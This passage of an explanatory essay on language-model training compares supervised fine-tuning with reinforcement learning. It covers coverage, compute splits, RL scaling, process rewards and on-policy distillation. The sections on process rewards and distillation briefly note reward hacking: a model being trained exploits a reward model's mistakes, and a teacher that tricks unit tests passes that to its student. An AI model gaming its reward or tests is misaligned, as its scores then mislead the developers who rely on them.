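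Reusing the same successful answers amplifies chance patterns in them. If half of a small sample happens to begin with "First", training on it repeatedly pulls the model towards beginning 50% of its answers that way. With fresh samples at each step, later updates would correct this.

Experiments mostly agree with this analysis. *Iterative RandOpt* classifies several well-known filtered-SFT methods, such as STaR and RAFT, as policy gradients that use only successes. Xiong and colleagues found that filtered SFT nearly matched GRPO when trained on fresh attempts at many problems. Chaudhry found a larger gap when reusing one set of attempts, mostly at easy problems, and fresh attempts closed only part of that gap.

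So Millidge's evidence is weaker than he suggests. Repeated SFT on a model's own successes is sometimes clearly worse than RL, but corrections to irrelevant tokens don't seem to be the main reason. His explanation works better for pre-training and for SFT on other people's text, where those corrections don't cancel.

### Effects on other abilities

If SFT on someone else's text teaches the writer's habits along with the task, it should also affect what the model does elsewhere. Chu and colleagues tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. They trained models with one rule for the value of the face cards and tested them with another. RL improved performance under the new rule, while further SFT made it worse. The RL runs started from models that had already had some SFT, so the study doesn't compare RL alone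 with SFT alone.

A later paper, *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, found a more limited advantage for RL. It trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on questions about cause and effect. The models trained with RL did better than those trained with SFT on types of question they hadn't been trained on, but only for some combinations of model size and training questions.

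Transfer also depends on the subject. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four students on the other three subjects. In nine of the 12 combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the untrained model's measured accuracy. Training on mathematics helped most, with a guaranteed gain of 25.9 points on general knowledge. The worst result came from training on database queries and testing on mathematics, where the guaranteed accuracy was 4 points below the untrained model's measured accuracy. That doesn't prove the model got worse, because the guaranteed accuracy is always lower than the measured accuracy.

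RL can also damage an ability it doesn't train. In Wang and colleagues' study, RL on the 1,209 mathematics problems lowered the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 42.2%. RL on the geometry problem alone raised that accuracy to 55.8%.

*RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, is the best-known evidence that RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT. They found that how much a model forgot depended on how far its answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. RL tends to keep this distance small because the model learns from answers it already gives. SFT on outside text can move the model much further to reach the same accuracy.

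Their finding limits how much of RL's lower forgetting can be attributed to outcome rewards. In a small-scale test, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when the researchers chose its training labels to keep the KL divergence as low as possible. A developer who wants to preserve a model's other abilities may therefore be able to use SFT if the demonstrations stay close to what the model would have written.

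## How to divide compute between the two signals

A developer with a fixed amount of compute must decide how much to use for pre-training before starting RL. Some pre-training is necessary because a model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write any particular 20-token answer about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, so it would never receive a reward. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go without human examples, but a player in those games has few legal moves to choose from, and even a game of random moves ends in a result.

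### What pre-training has to supply

RL can only reinforce answers that the model already gives some of the time. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a way to measure how well a base model meets this requirement. For N attempts, they define its coverage profile as

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \text{data}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

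Here y is a whole answer drawn from the training data's distribution. The formula gives the share of such answers that the model is at least N times less likely to produce than that distribution is, so a low value is good. The paper proves that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work well. For RL, it mentions only a common belief that methods such as GRPO need some form of coverage.

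The invented models C and D show how coverage differs from accuracy. C reproduces the right text for 999 of every 1,000 prompts but has practically no chance on the other one, while D succeeds only 0.7% of the time on every prompt. D makes each right text about 150 times too rare, so its coverage profile is 0 for any N above that, whereas C's stays at 0.1% however large N gets. With 2,000 attempts per prompt, D would solve practically all of them and give RL successes to reinforce, but C would still give RL none on the prompts it can't handle. Next-token training favors D over C, and that choice looks like a mistake if training stops there but much better if RL comes next.

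Chen and colleagues also ask whether a low next-token loss guarantees good coverage. One guarantee follows from the KL divergence between the data and the model, measured over whole texts:

$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{\text{KL}}{\log(N/e)}$$

This formula is nearly useless for long texts. Suppose an excellent model has a divergence of 0.01 per token. For 100 tokens the total is 1, and the formula guarantees a coverage profile of at most 10% with about 60,000 attempts. For 1,000 tokens the total is 10, and the same guarantee takes about 10⁴⁴ attempts.

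Their main theorem shows that next-token training does much better than this. If a model gives a training text 1/N of its true probability, its loss on that text is log N higher than the true distribution's, so a model that does this to many texts can't have the lowest loss. For a simple class of models with d adjustable parameters, the coverage profile after training on n texts is roughly d/n, times factors that grow only logarithmically with text length.

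Answers that hardly matter can also make the KL divergence high. If one answer in 1,000 is of a kind that never appears in the training set, the model may give it a probability of zero. The divergence is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.1%.

In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, the divergence grew in proportion to answer length, but coverage didn't get worse. During training, the divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the one that solved the most problems when allowed many attempts at each. A developer choosing a checkpoint for RL therefore has reason to measure pass@k as well as loss.

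The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data exactly. The data also have to contain good answers. If only 10% of the training texts on a subject are correct, the model needs about ten times as many attempts to find a correct one as to reproduce a typical one.

### Whether RL adds new abilities

If RL works only when the base model already gives good answers occasionally, it might do nothing except make those answers more common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is true of current RLVR. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with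 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

In another run, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. A hypothetical example with two problems shows how both can happen.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on problem 1 | 30% | 80% |
| Pass rate on problem 2 | 1% | 0.1% |
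| Average pass@1 | 15.5% | 40% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues used groups of eight attempts in that run. At a pass rate of 1%, 92% of such groups contain no success, so problem 2 would seldom produce an update. The constant updates from problem 1 would change the same parameters and could make the rare solution to problem 2 even rarer.

A model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. Results were similar in programming, where lucky guesses are even less likely because a solution had to pass every unit test. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to solutions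 written by the RL-trained model, but they tested this on only two problems.

Using 32 attempts per prompt in RL instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Making the RL-trained model's output as varied as the base model's didn't close the gap either. But next-token training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k above the base model's at every k tested. This makes sense if RL works with what the model already writes, because text from a stronger model can contain methods that the student would almost never produce.

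Some researchers dispute the claim that RL only makes existing answers more common. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the debate, citing Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that RL combined skills from pre-training into new ones, and Sun and colleagues (2025), who found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and failure on others. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) asserts that more RL lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do however much computation they used at answer time, including many of METR's tasks.

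Part of the disagreement depends on how many attempts the base model gets. Suppose a task needs five consecutive steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes the task once in 100,000 attempts on average, so its pass@256 is about 0.3%, but with a million attempts it would almost certainly succeed. If RL on shorter tasks raises each step to 90%, the model completes the whole task 59% of the time. Researchers could call this either a new ability or a more reliable use of old ones. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would succeed with an astronomical number of attempts, so they limit their tests to numbers that are practical to run.

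A developer can decide how to divide compute without settling what counts as new. They only need to know whether extra pre-training or extra RL would raise the success rate more at the number of attempts users will make.

### The chess experiments

Shen and colleagues measured this with chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens, and the vocabulary has 81. They then used SFT to teach the models to write several possible continuations before choosing a move. In RL, the models solved puzzles with a single correct line of play, and an attempt got a reward of 1 only if every move was right.

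In their main RL experiments, Shen and colleagues used models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. They started RL on each size from checkpoints with different amounts of pre-training, which gave 36 combinations. They counted 10 operations per parameter for each rollout token instead of the usual 8, because they also ran a copy of the earlier model to compute the penalty for drifting from it.

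The best split at each total budget was the one that gave the highest pass@1. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best split rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, starting RL early didn't help because the extra RL couldn't make up for a weaker starting model. At larger budgets, further pre-training brought diminishing gains, and RL became the better use of the additional compute.

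According to a formula fitted to all the runs, the best share of compute for RL was about 20% at budgets where the 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice, and about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model did. The predicted score changes little near the best split, so missing it slightly lowers the score only a little.

The results for 16 attempts were very different. For the smallest model, pass@16 rose sharply early in RL and then more slowly. For the larger models, it stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly, so extra pre-training often raised pass@16 more than extra RL did. A developer who can check many attempts automatically should therefore put a larger share of compute into pre-training than one whose users see a single answer.

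#### Predicting the result of RL from pre-training

The formula has two parts:

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - 20\big)$$

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, L is the next-token loss on human games after pre-training, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pre-training tokens. C_RL is the RL compute, in operations. The term f(L) is the value of R after 10²⁰ operations of RL, and g is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

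With the fitted constants, f(L) is about 0.031 + 130e^(−12.85L). A model with a loss of 0.55 should reach 14% after RL, and one with a loss of 0.50 should reach 24%. A separate, noisier fit puts their scores before RL at about 6% and 10%. RL should therefore widen the better pre-trained model's lead from about 4 points to 10.

Pre-training loss predicted the models' ranking after RL almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at low RL compute and 0.99 at 10²⁰ operations. Models pre-trained on more tokens also improved more from added RL compute. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about 1.7 percentage points to the gain from every tenfold increase in RL compute, while a tenfold increase in model size added less.

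To test the formula, Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted its result from the others. The typical error was about 2 points. When they left out every run of the largest model, the error on those runs rose to nearly 5 points, so the formula is less reliable for models larger than the ones used to fit it.

#### What RL did to the moves

If RL only makes a model's likely moves more likely, its effect should be roughly to raise the probability of each move to some power α greater than 1, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This sharpening never changes how the moves rank by probability. With α = 2, for example, two moves with probabilities of 60% and 30% would end up in a ratio of 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

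Shen and colleagues tried this formula on a model with 50 million parameters. By their measure, the best single value of α accounted for only 17% of the change in move probabilities after 750 steps of RL. The effect of RL depended on the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%. It also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured, which helps explain why pass@16 barely rose.

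In one hard puzzle, the pre-trained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95% and the right move almost none. SFT spread the probability over many moves, and RL then made the right move the most likely.

These findings don't contradict Yue and colleagues as much as they seem to. If a correct move has a probability of 4%, 16 attempts will include it about half the time, so the model could already find it before RL. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, an attempt succeeds 0.0064% of the time, and even 256 attempts would include a solution less than 2% of the time. RL that makes each of the three moves common would give the model a solution it had almost no chance of finding before.

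RL also improved the models' written analysis, mostly by making it broader. The models considered more and better alternatives, but they didn't look further ahead and still had trouble with continuations of more than five moves.

#### The check on mathematics

Shen and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for language by pre-training a model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, most of them mathematical text. They then applied the same SFT and RL to each of 14 checkpoints, taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens. A lower pre-training loss again predicted higher accuracy after RL, and checkpoints with more pre-training improved faster during RL.

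This supports the claim that good pre-training makes RL more productive. It is less informative about the best split, because the experiment used one model size and didn't estimate an RL share. Chess also differs from language in ways that could change the best split. The checker is exact, the model needs no knowledge of the world, and the loss falls much faster with additional tokens than for ordinary text. The shares of 20% to 32% are therefore weak evidence about how to split a large language model's budget. The finding that the best RL share grows with the budget is more likely to hold for large language models, though none of the researchers had the budget to test it at that scale.

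### How RL's gains grow with compute

Shen and colleagues' formula gives the same gain for every tenfold increase in RL compute, which can't continue indefinitely because no score exceeds 100%. They treat it as an approximation to the middle of an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that Khatri and colleagues (2025) proposed for RL on a given model:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{\gamma}}$$

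R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited RL, C_mid is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and γ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 80% and γ is 1. The score is 25% at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 75% at ten times C_mid and 79% at a hundred times C_mid. A developer who stopped at C_mid would see rapid progress and have little idea where the ceiling was.

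Shen and colleagues could estimate ceilings only for their 20-million-parameter model, because the larger ones would have needed about ten times as much RL compute to level off. The ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for checkpoints with lower pre-training loss. If those estimates are right, no amount of RL with this method would have let the worst checkpoint catch up with the best.

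#### Ord's comparison with inference

Developers can also improve answers by using more compute each time the model runs, called inference compute, for example by letting it reason for longer. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares this with increasing RL compute, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME problems, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

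The RL line is about half as steep, so it takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times as much compute. A later chart for o3 roughly agrees, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Ord also notes that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to perform equally well, as he would expect from o3's tenfold increase in RL compute.

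The comparison with pre-training is rougher. Earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more pre-training compute, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. By Ord's conversion between RL and inference compute, achieving the same gain through RL alone would take a million times more RL compute.

Even when RL improves performance this inefficiently, increasing it can add little to total training compute while it makes up a small part of training. The table shows the effect of increasing RL compute tenfold. The last column gives the lifetime inference compute above which the increase saves more compute than it uses, assuming, following Ord, that it cuts the tokens needed for a given performance to a third.

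| RL compute ÷ pre-training compute, before the increase | Total training compute grows by a factor of | Break-even inference compute ÷ pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 13.5 |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. He says that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so the first tenfold increase was an easy choice. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the same increase saves more compute than it uses only if inference takes more than 13.5 times as much as pre-training did. Writing in October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase that would take relatively little compute.

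#### Objections to the estimate

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data are too limited for strong conclusions. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better RL methods can also make the line steeper. Epoch AI cites a study in which one method had more than twice GRPO's slope, though with much less compute than o1 or o3 used. If the RL line were twice as steep, matching 100 times more inference would take 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000 times more.

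Epoch AI also argues that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, an OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, a newer OpenAI model needed only 5 million, but it cost more per token, so the total price fell only about threefold. Epoch AI very roughly estimates the general trend at 5 to 10 times a year. This decline reduces what a developer can save by using RL to shorten answers, so it weakens both Ord's worry about inference costs and some of the case for spending more on RL.

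Ord connects RL's poor returns to the small amount of information in each reward, but a constant disadvantage can't explain a flatter line. Suppose a score grows as a + b log₁₀ C for an efficient method, and that RL needs k times as much compute for every gain. Its score is then

$$a + b\log_{10}\frac{C}{k} = (a - b\log_{10} k) + b\log_{10} C$$

The slope is still b, and a k of 10,000 only moves the line four tenfold steps to the right.

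But rollouts that get longer during training could flatten the line. In DeepSeek's chart for R1-Zero, the average answer grew fairly steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. When length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If the score depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, the line is then half as steep as with rollouts of constant length.

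A halved slope would explain a 10,000-fold penalty instead of a 100-fold one, but not the millionfold penalty relative to pre-training. Training repeatedly on a limited set of tasks could explain some of the rest, since the model would eventually master them without improving as much on others. Developers can address both causes by limiting the length of rollouts or building more tasks, so the slope in OpenAI's early charts may not be a permanent property of RL.

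### How much compute developers spend on RL

Companies rarely say how they divide their training compute. The clearest public indication in Ord's essay is a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, which suggests that RL used about as much compute as pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point by October 2025 but were probably close. His figures for o1 and o3, where RL adds about 1% and 10% to pre-training compute, are illustrations and not numbers from OpenAI.

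Reflection's figures for Beam show how much the share of compute that goes to rollouts depends on their length. By the usual count of operations, 100 million rollouts would take about 6% as much compute as pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens if each rollout were 10,000 tokens long, and 56% as much if each were 100,000.

Because chips are often idle during rollouts, RL usually takes up a larger share of chip-hours than of operations. Shen and colleagues' frontier is based on operations, so a developer who pays by the hour might want to do less RL than it suggests.

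The RL budget also has to be divided among generating attempts, updating the model and scoring. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compared ways of splitting a fixed amount of compute. For a model with 3 billion parameters and rewards from simple rules, using about 72% of the compute for updates gave the highest training reward. When a second model scored the attempts, the best share for updates fell to about 44%, partly because the scoring itself used compute. The best split also depended on the test used to compare the trained models. These were small experiments with two attempts per prompt, so the percentages probably won't apply elsewhere, but the results show that two runs with the same RL budget can be quite different.

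Grok 4's apparent RL share of about 50% is well above the 20% to 32% in the chess experiments, but two differences between chess and language could justify it. The chess models trained on the same game in both stages, whereas RL can train a language model on work that seldom appears in its pre-training text, such as operating software over hundreds of steps. Useful text is also limited, so a developer who has already trained on most of it gets less from additional pre-training than the chess formula would predict.

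## Training signals between the token and the whole task

Some methods let the model write its own attempt, as RL does, and then score parts of it instead of only the result. They need a way to score an unfinished attempt.

| Method | Who scores the attempt | What the scorer knows that the student doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Process rewards | People, or a model trained to judge steps | Which steps people approved, or which led to success in earlier attempts |
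| On-policy distillation | A separate teacher model | Whatever its own training taught it |
| Self-distillation | The same model | A reference solution, or whether the attempt passed |

The student also learns the scorer's mistakes. Many of the savings reported for these methods leave out the resources used to train the scorer.

### Process rewards

A process reward is a score for one step of an attempt, such as a line of a calculation. In attempt 3 at 17 × 24, the step "17 × 25 = 425" would get a good score and "425 − 17 = 418" a bad one. Each token gets the score of its step, so training no longer discourages the correct shortcut along with the incorrect subtraction.

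In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared reward models trained on steps with reward models trained on outcomes. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per mathematics problem from a small model, and used a large process reward model instead of human labellers. They trained new reward models on three kinds of label: the large model's rating of each step, its rating of the whole solution, and a check of the final answer. They then used each new reward model to pick one solution out of 500. The models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data.

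Verdicts on whole solutions also worked noticeably better than checks of the final answer alone. An answer check passes solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the dataset contained many such solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore consider the whole-solution verdicts the more relevant baseline.

The comparison held the number of solutions constant but not the amount of labelling. A ten-step solution can supply ten step labels but only one outcome label, and a person would have to judge every step to provide the ten. Picking among finished solutions is also easier for a reward model than guiding RL, where the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek tried process rewards while developing R1 and gave them up.

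### Recovering step scores from outcomes

Developers may not need to collect step labels if outcomes already contain the same information. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) assume that an attempt's total reward is the sum of hidden rewards for its steps. If steps a and b together earn 1.0, and steps a and c earn 0.4, then b is worth 0.6 more than c, although nobody scored either one. With enough attempts, a least-squares fit can separate the steps' rewards.

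They prove that rewards fitted to n attempts of H steps each misjudge a new model's average reward by at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where M is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures how well the data cover what the new model does. It is the largest ratio between how often the new model takes a given step in a given situation and how often the old model did.

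The main advance in the proof is that C concerns single steps instead of whole attempts. Suppose the old model had even odds of choosing correctly at each of 20 steps, and the new one always chooses correctly. Each correct choice is now twice as likely, so C can be as low as 2, but a fully correct attempt is about a million times as likely. Standard guarantees for learning from step labels depend on the same C. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from the algorithms developers use, not from information that outcomes lack.

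The equivalence still allows large differences in the amount of data needed. If the error grows with H^{3/2}, the number of attempts needed to guarantee a given error grows with H³, so a task with ten times as many steps could need 1,000 times as many attempts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a much smaller gap. It finds that a verifier that has to check n steps needs roughly n/ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels. If the constant in front of the formula is 1, that is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

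C also loses its favourable value in language. In a board game, many games pass through the same position. A language model's situation is the entire text so far, which includes every earlier choice, so the ratio for the last of the 20 choices is again about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of DPO. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees very little for either outcomes or step labels.

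Another result from Jia and colleagues is more useful to developers who have a checker. A developer can interrupt an attempt after any step, let the model finish it several times, and count the successes. Jia and colleagues prove that using this success rate as the step's score can favour worse solutions. Using the change in the success rate, which is the step's advantage, avoids this problem when the estimates are accurate.

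Suppose opening A gives the model an 80% chance of success whatever it does next. Opening B leads to a choice that alone determines whether the model succeeds, and the model currently chooses correctly half the time. The model picks the two openings equally often, so its overall chance of success starts at 65%.

| Route | Success rates after each step | Sum | Changes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
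| A | 0.80, 0.80 | 1.60 | +0.15, 0 | +0.15 |
| B, then the right choice | 0.50, 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.15, +0.50 | +0.35 |

Training on success rates favours A, although B can succeed every time. The changes in success rate add up to the final rate minus the starting one, so training on them favours the better route. A perfect value function would give the same scores.

The counting takes a lot of computation. Eight continuations from each of 20 steps make 160 continuations, each about half as long as a full attempt on average, so labelling one attempt requires generating about as much text as 80 new attempts. Developers can reduce this computation by training a process reward model on a collection of such counts and using it to score new attempts.

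### From steps to tokens

A single step can contain hundreds of tokens. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, divide its score among them. They define a token's influence as the change in the process reward model's score when a meaningless padding token takes its place. Running the reward model once per token would take too long, so they estimate every influence from one pass forward and one back:

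$$I_i \approx \text{grad}_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_{\varnothing})$$

Here R is the score of the step, e_i is the list of numbers that represents token i inside the reward model, and e_∅ is the list for the padding token. The token's reward is then

$$r_i = R\left(1 + \eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\right)$$

with η usually set to 0.5. Suppose a three-token step has a score of 0.8 and the tokens have influences of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. Their rewards are 1.04, 0.92 and 0.84. Wu and colleagues add these to the ordinary GRPO advantage, so the final answer still counts.

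Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained this way and tested on seven mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 48.0% with GRPO alone, 50.6% when every token also got its step's score, and 53.8% when that score was divided among the step's tokens. With weaker process reward models, the average fell to 52.4% or 50.0%, so the choice of reward model mattered about as much as the method.

The 3.2-point gain from dividing the scores is surprisingly large given how little the division changes the rewards. In a step of 100 tokens, the average token's reward rises by only 0.5%. The formula also doesn't account for whether a token's influence was good or bad. The third token in the example lowered the step's score but still got a bonus. When Wu and colleagues took the sign into account, the average result fell to 52.6%. More accurate credit may therefore not explain the whole gain.

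Wu and colleagues also report that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reached GRPO's best score on AIME 2025 in a third to a quarter as many training steps. But each step takes about 3.3 times as many operations as in GRPO, which cancels most of the saving in compute. A forward and backward pass through the 7-billion-parameter reward model takes about 28 billion operations per token, while the small model needs about 12 billion to generate a token and learn from it. The saving in chip-hours should be larger, because the reward model can process a whole attempt at once.

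### On-policy distillation

A process reward model judges whether a step is right. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model instead shows how likely it would have been to write the same token itself. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher reads it and computes a probability for each token. The usual score, which Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains in detail, is

$$A_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

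Training then uses A_t as the token's advantage in an ordinary policy gradient. Averaged over the tokens the student might write, A_t equals the negative reverse KL divergence between student and teacher, which is zero only when their predictions match.

Here are three tokens from attempt 3 at 17 × 24, with invented probabilities.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
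|---|---|---|---|
| "25" after "17 ×" | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |
| "425" after "17 × 25 =" | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.17 |
| "418" after "425 − 17 =" | 0.50 | 0.01 | −3.91 |

GRPO gave all three tokens the same advantage, −0.58. The teacher's scores assign most of the penalty to the failed subtraction. They also discourage the shortcut through 25, even though the shortcut is correct, because the teacher uses it less often than the student does. The score measures agreement with the teacher, so it reflects the teacher's habits as well as accuracy.

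The teacher also scores each token based on the tokens before it. In attempt 4, the student wrote "3 × 24 = 62" and ended with "480 − 62 = 418". The teacher would penalise "62" but not the wrong final answer, because 480 − 62 is 418. Thinking Machines gives a real example, a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The teacher penalised the phrases where the student began to treat the question as pure arithmetic, but not the wrong final answer.

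Scoring each token separately saves compute and labor. The student can learn from an unfinished attempt, the teacher scores the student's text in one pass instead of generating its own, and nobody has to build a checker. But if the teacher tricks unit tests, a student that matches it will too, so Thinking Machines' description of the score as "unhackable" is true only in the sense that a good score requires matching the teacher.

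### What the reported savings compare

Thinking Machines reports several savings for on-policy distillation, each against a different baseline.

| Saving | Compared with | Cost left out |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times less compute | SFT on 2 million solutions | Writing those solutions |
| About 18 times fewer chip-hours | The same SFT | Writing those solutions |
| About 30 times less compute | The same SFT, including the writing | Training the teacher |
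| 10 times fewer chip-hours | RL, in the Qwen team's own report | Training the teacher |
| 50 to 100 times less compute | The RL that produced the teacher | That RL |

The top three rows come from one experiment. Thinking Machines first used SFT to train Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 solutions written by a reasoning model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps. The 70% for SFT on 2 million solutions is an estimate, which Thinking Machines extrapolated from the earlier part of the SFT curve.

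The savings also cover only the improvement from 60% to 70%. Including the compute for the first 400,000 solutions on both sides of the comparison reduces the factor of 9 to about 3.5 and the factor of 30 to about 4.4. This kind of initial training is often necessary because distillation can't reinforce tokens that the student never generates.

In the Qwen team's comparison, on-policy distillation took 1,800 chip-hours and reached 74.4% on AIME 2024, while RL took 17,920 and reached 67.6%. That is a large advantage for a developer who already has a strong teacher, but it doesn't show that a developer without one could reach 74.4% with so little compute.

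For the last row of the table, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, whereas RL had taken 70. Distillation also used shorter attempts and smaller batches, which saved more compute. But RL followed by distillation takes more compute than RL alone, and here it only reproduces a model that already exists. The experiment measures how quickly a student can learn what RL has found. Thinking Machines interprets the result to mean that RL uses most of its compute to search for good strategies, and that copying a strategy takes little compute once RL has found it.

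The saving is easier to defend when the developer already has the teacher. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of its company documents and general chat. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher that needed no new training, then brought instruction-following back to 83% and raised the document score to 41%.

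### When a better teacher doesn't help

A higher-scoring teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried two teachers with the same student, the 1.5-billion-parameter model R1-Distill-1.5B. One teacher was R1-Distill-7B, a larger model from the same family, and the other was JustRL-1.5B, the student itself after RL. R1-Distill-7B was slightly better at mathematics than JustRL-1.5B, but the student learned nothing useful from it. With JustRL-1.5B as its teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them.

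Li and colleagues then reversed the roles and made JustRL-1.5B the student. It lost everything it had gained from RL when its own pre-RL version was the teacher. It fell to almost the same level when R1-Distill-7B was the teacher, even though R1-Distill-7B scored slightly higher than the student did at the start. They conclude that students copy the teacher's way of reasoning, and that the two teachers reason alike despite their difference in size. A teacher has to have abilities that the student's earlier training didn't cover, and in these experiments those abilities came from RL.

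The teacher's style also has to be close enough to the student's. Li and colleagues measured this by the overlap between each model's 16 most likely next tokens. The overlap rose from about 72% to 91% in a successful run but barely changed in failed runs. SFT on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before distillation improved a run that otherwise went badly.

The larger teacher failed, but its scores were as informative about whole attempts as JustRL-1.5B's. When one correct and one incorrect attempt are picked at random, the correct one has the higher average score about 75% of the time with the larger teacher and 73% with JustRL-1.5B. The student still couldn't use the larger teacher's scores token by token. Li and colleagues suspect that the pushes on different tokens cancelled out, but they haven't tested this.

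Long attempts make the scores less useful. Distillation worked best when Li and colleagues limited attempts to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. At 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, training became unstable late in the run, and at 15,000 they found that the instability began at the ends of attempts and spread to earlier tokens. They also let the teacher take over unfinished attempts. When it took over after 1,000 of the student's tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher.

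Part of that decline would occur even with a perfect judge, because there is less chance to correct a failing attempt near its end. The instability is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that a teacher gives poor guidance when the text is unlike anything it would write itself. A reliable score for each token would be most valuable in agentic work, where attempts are very long, but the teacher may be least able to provide one there.

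### A model that teaches itself

Someone who can't solve a problem may still be able to follow its solution and see where their own attempt went wrong. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, apply this idea to language models in a method called OPSD. The student sees only the problem. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that also sees a reference solution y*, and it scores the student's attempt token by token. In one version of the method, the score is

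$$A_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, y^{*}, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Adding up these scores shows what the method rewards. If the model's probabilities were fully consistent with each other, Bayes' rule would give

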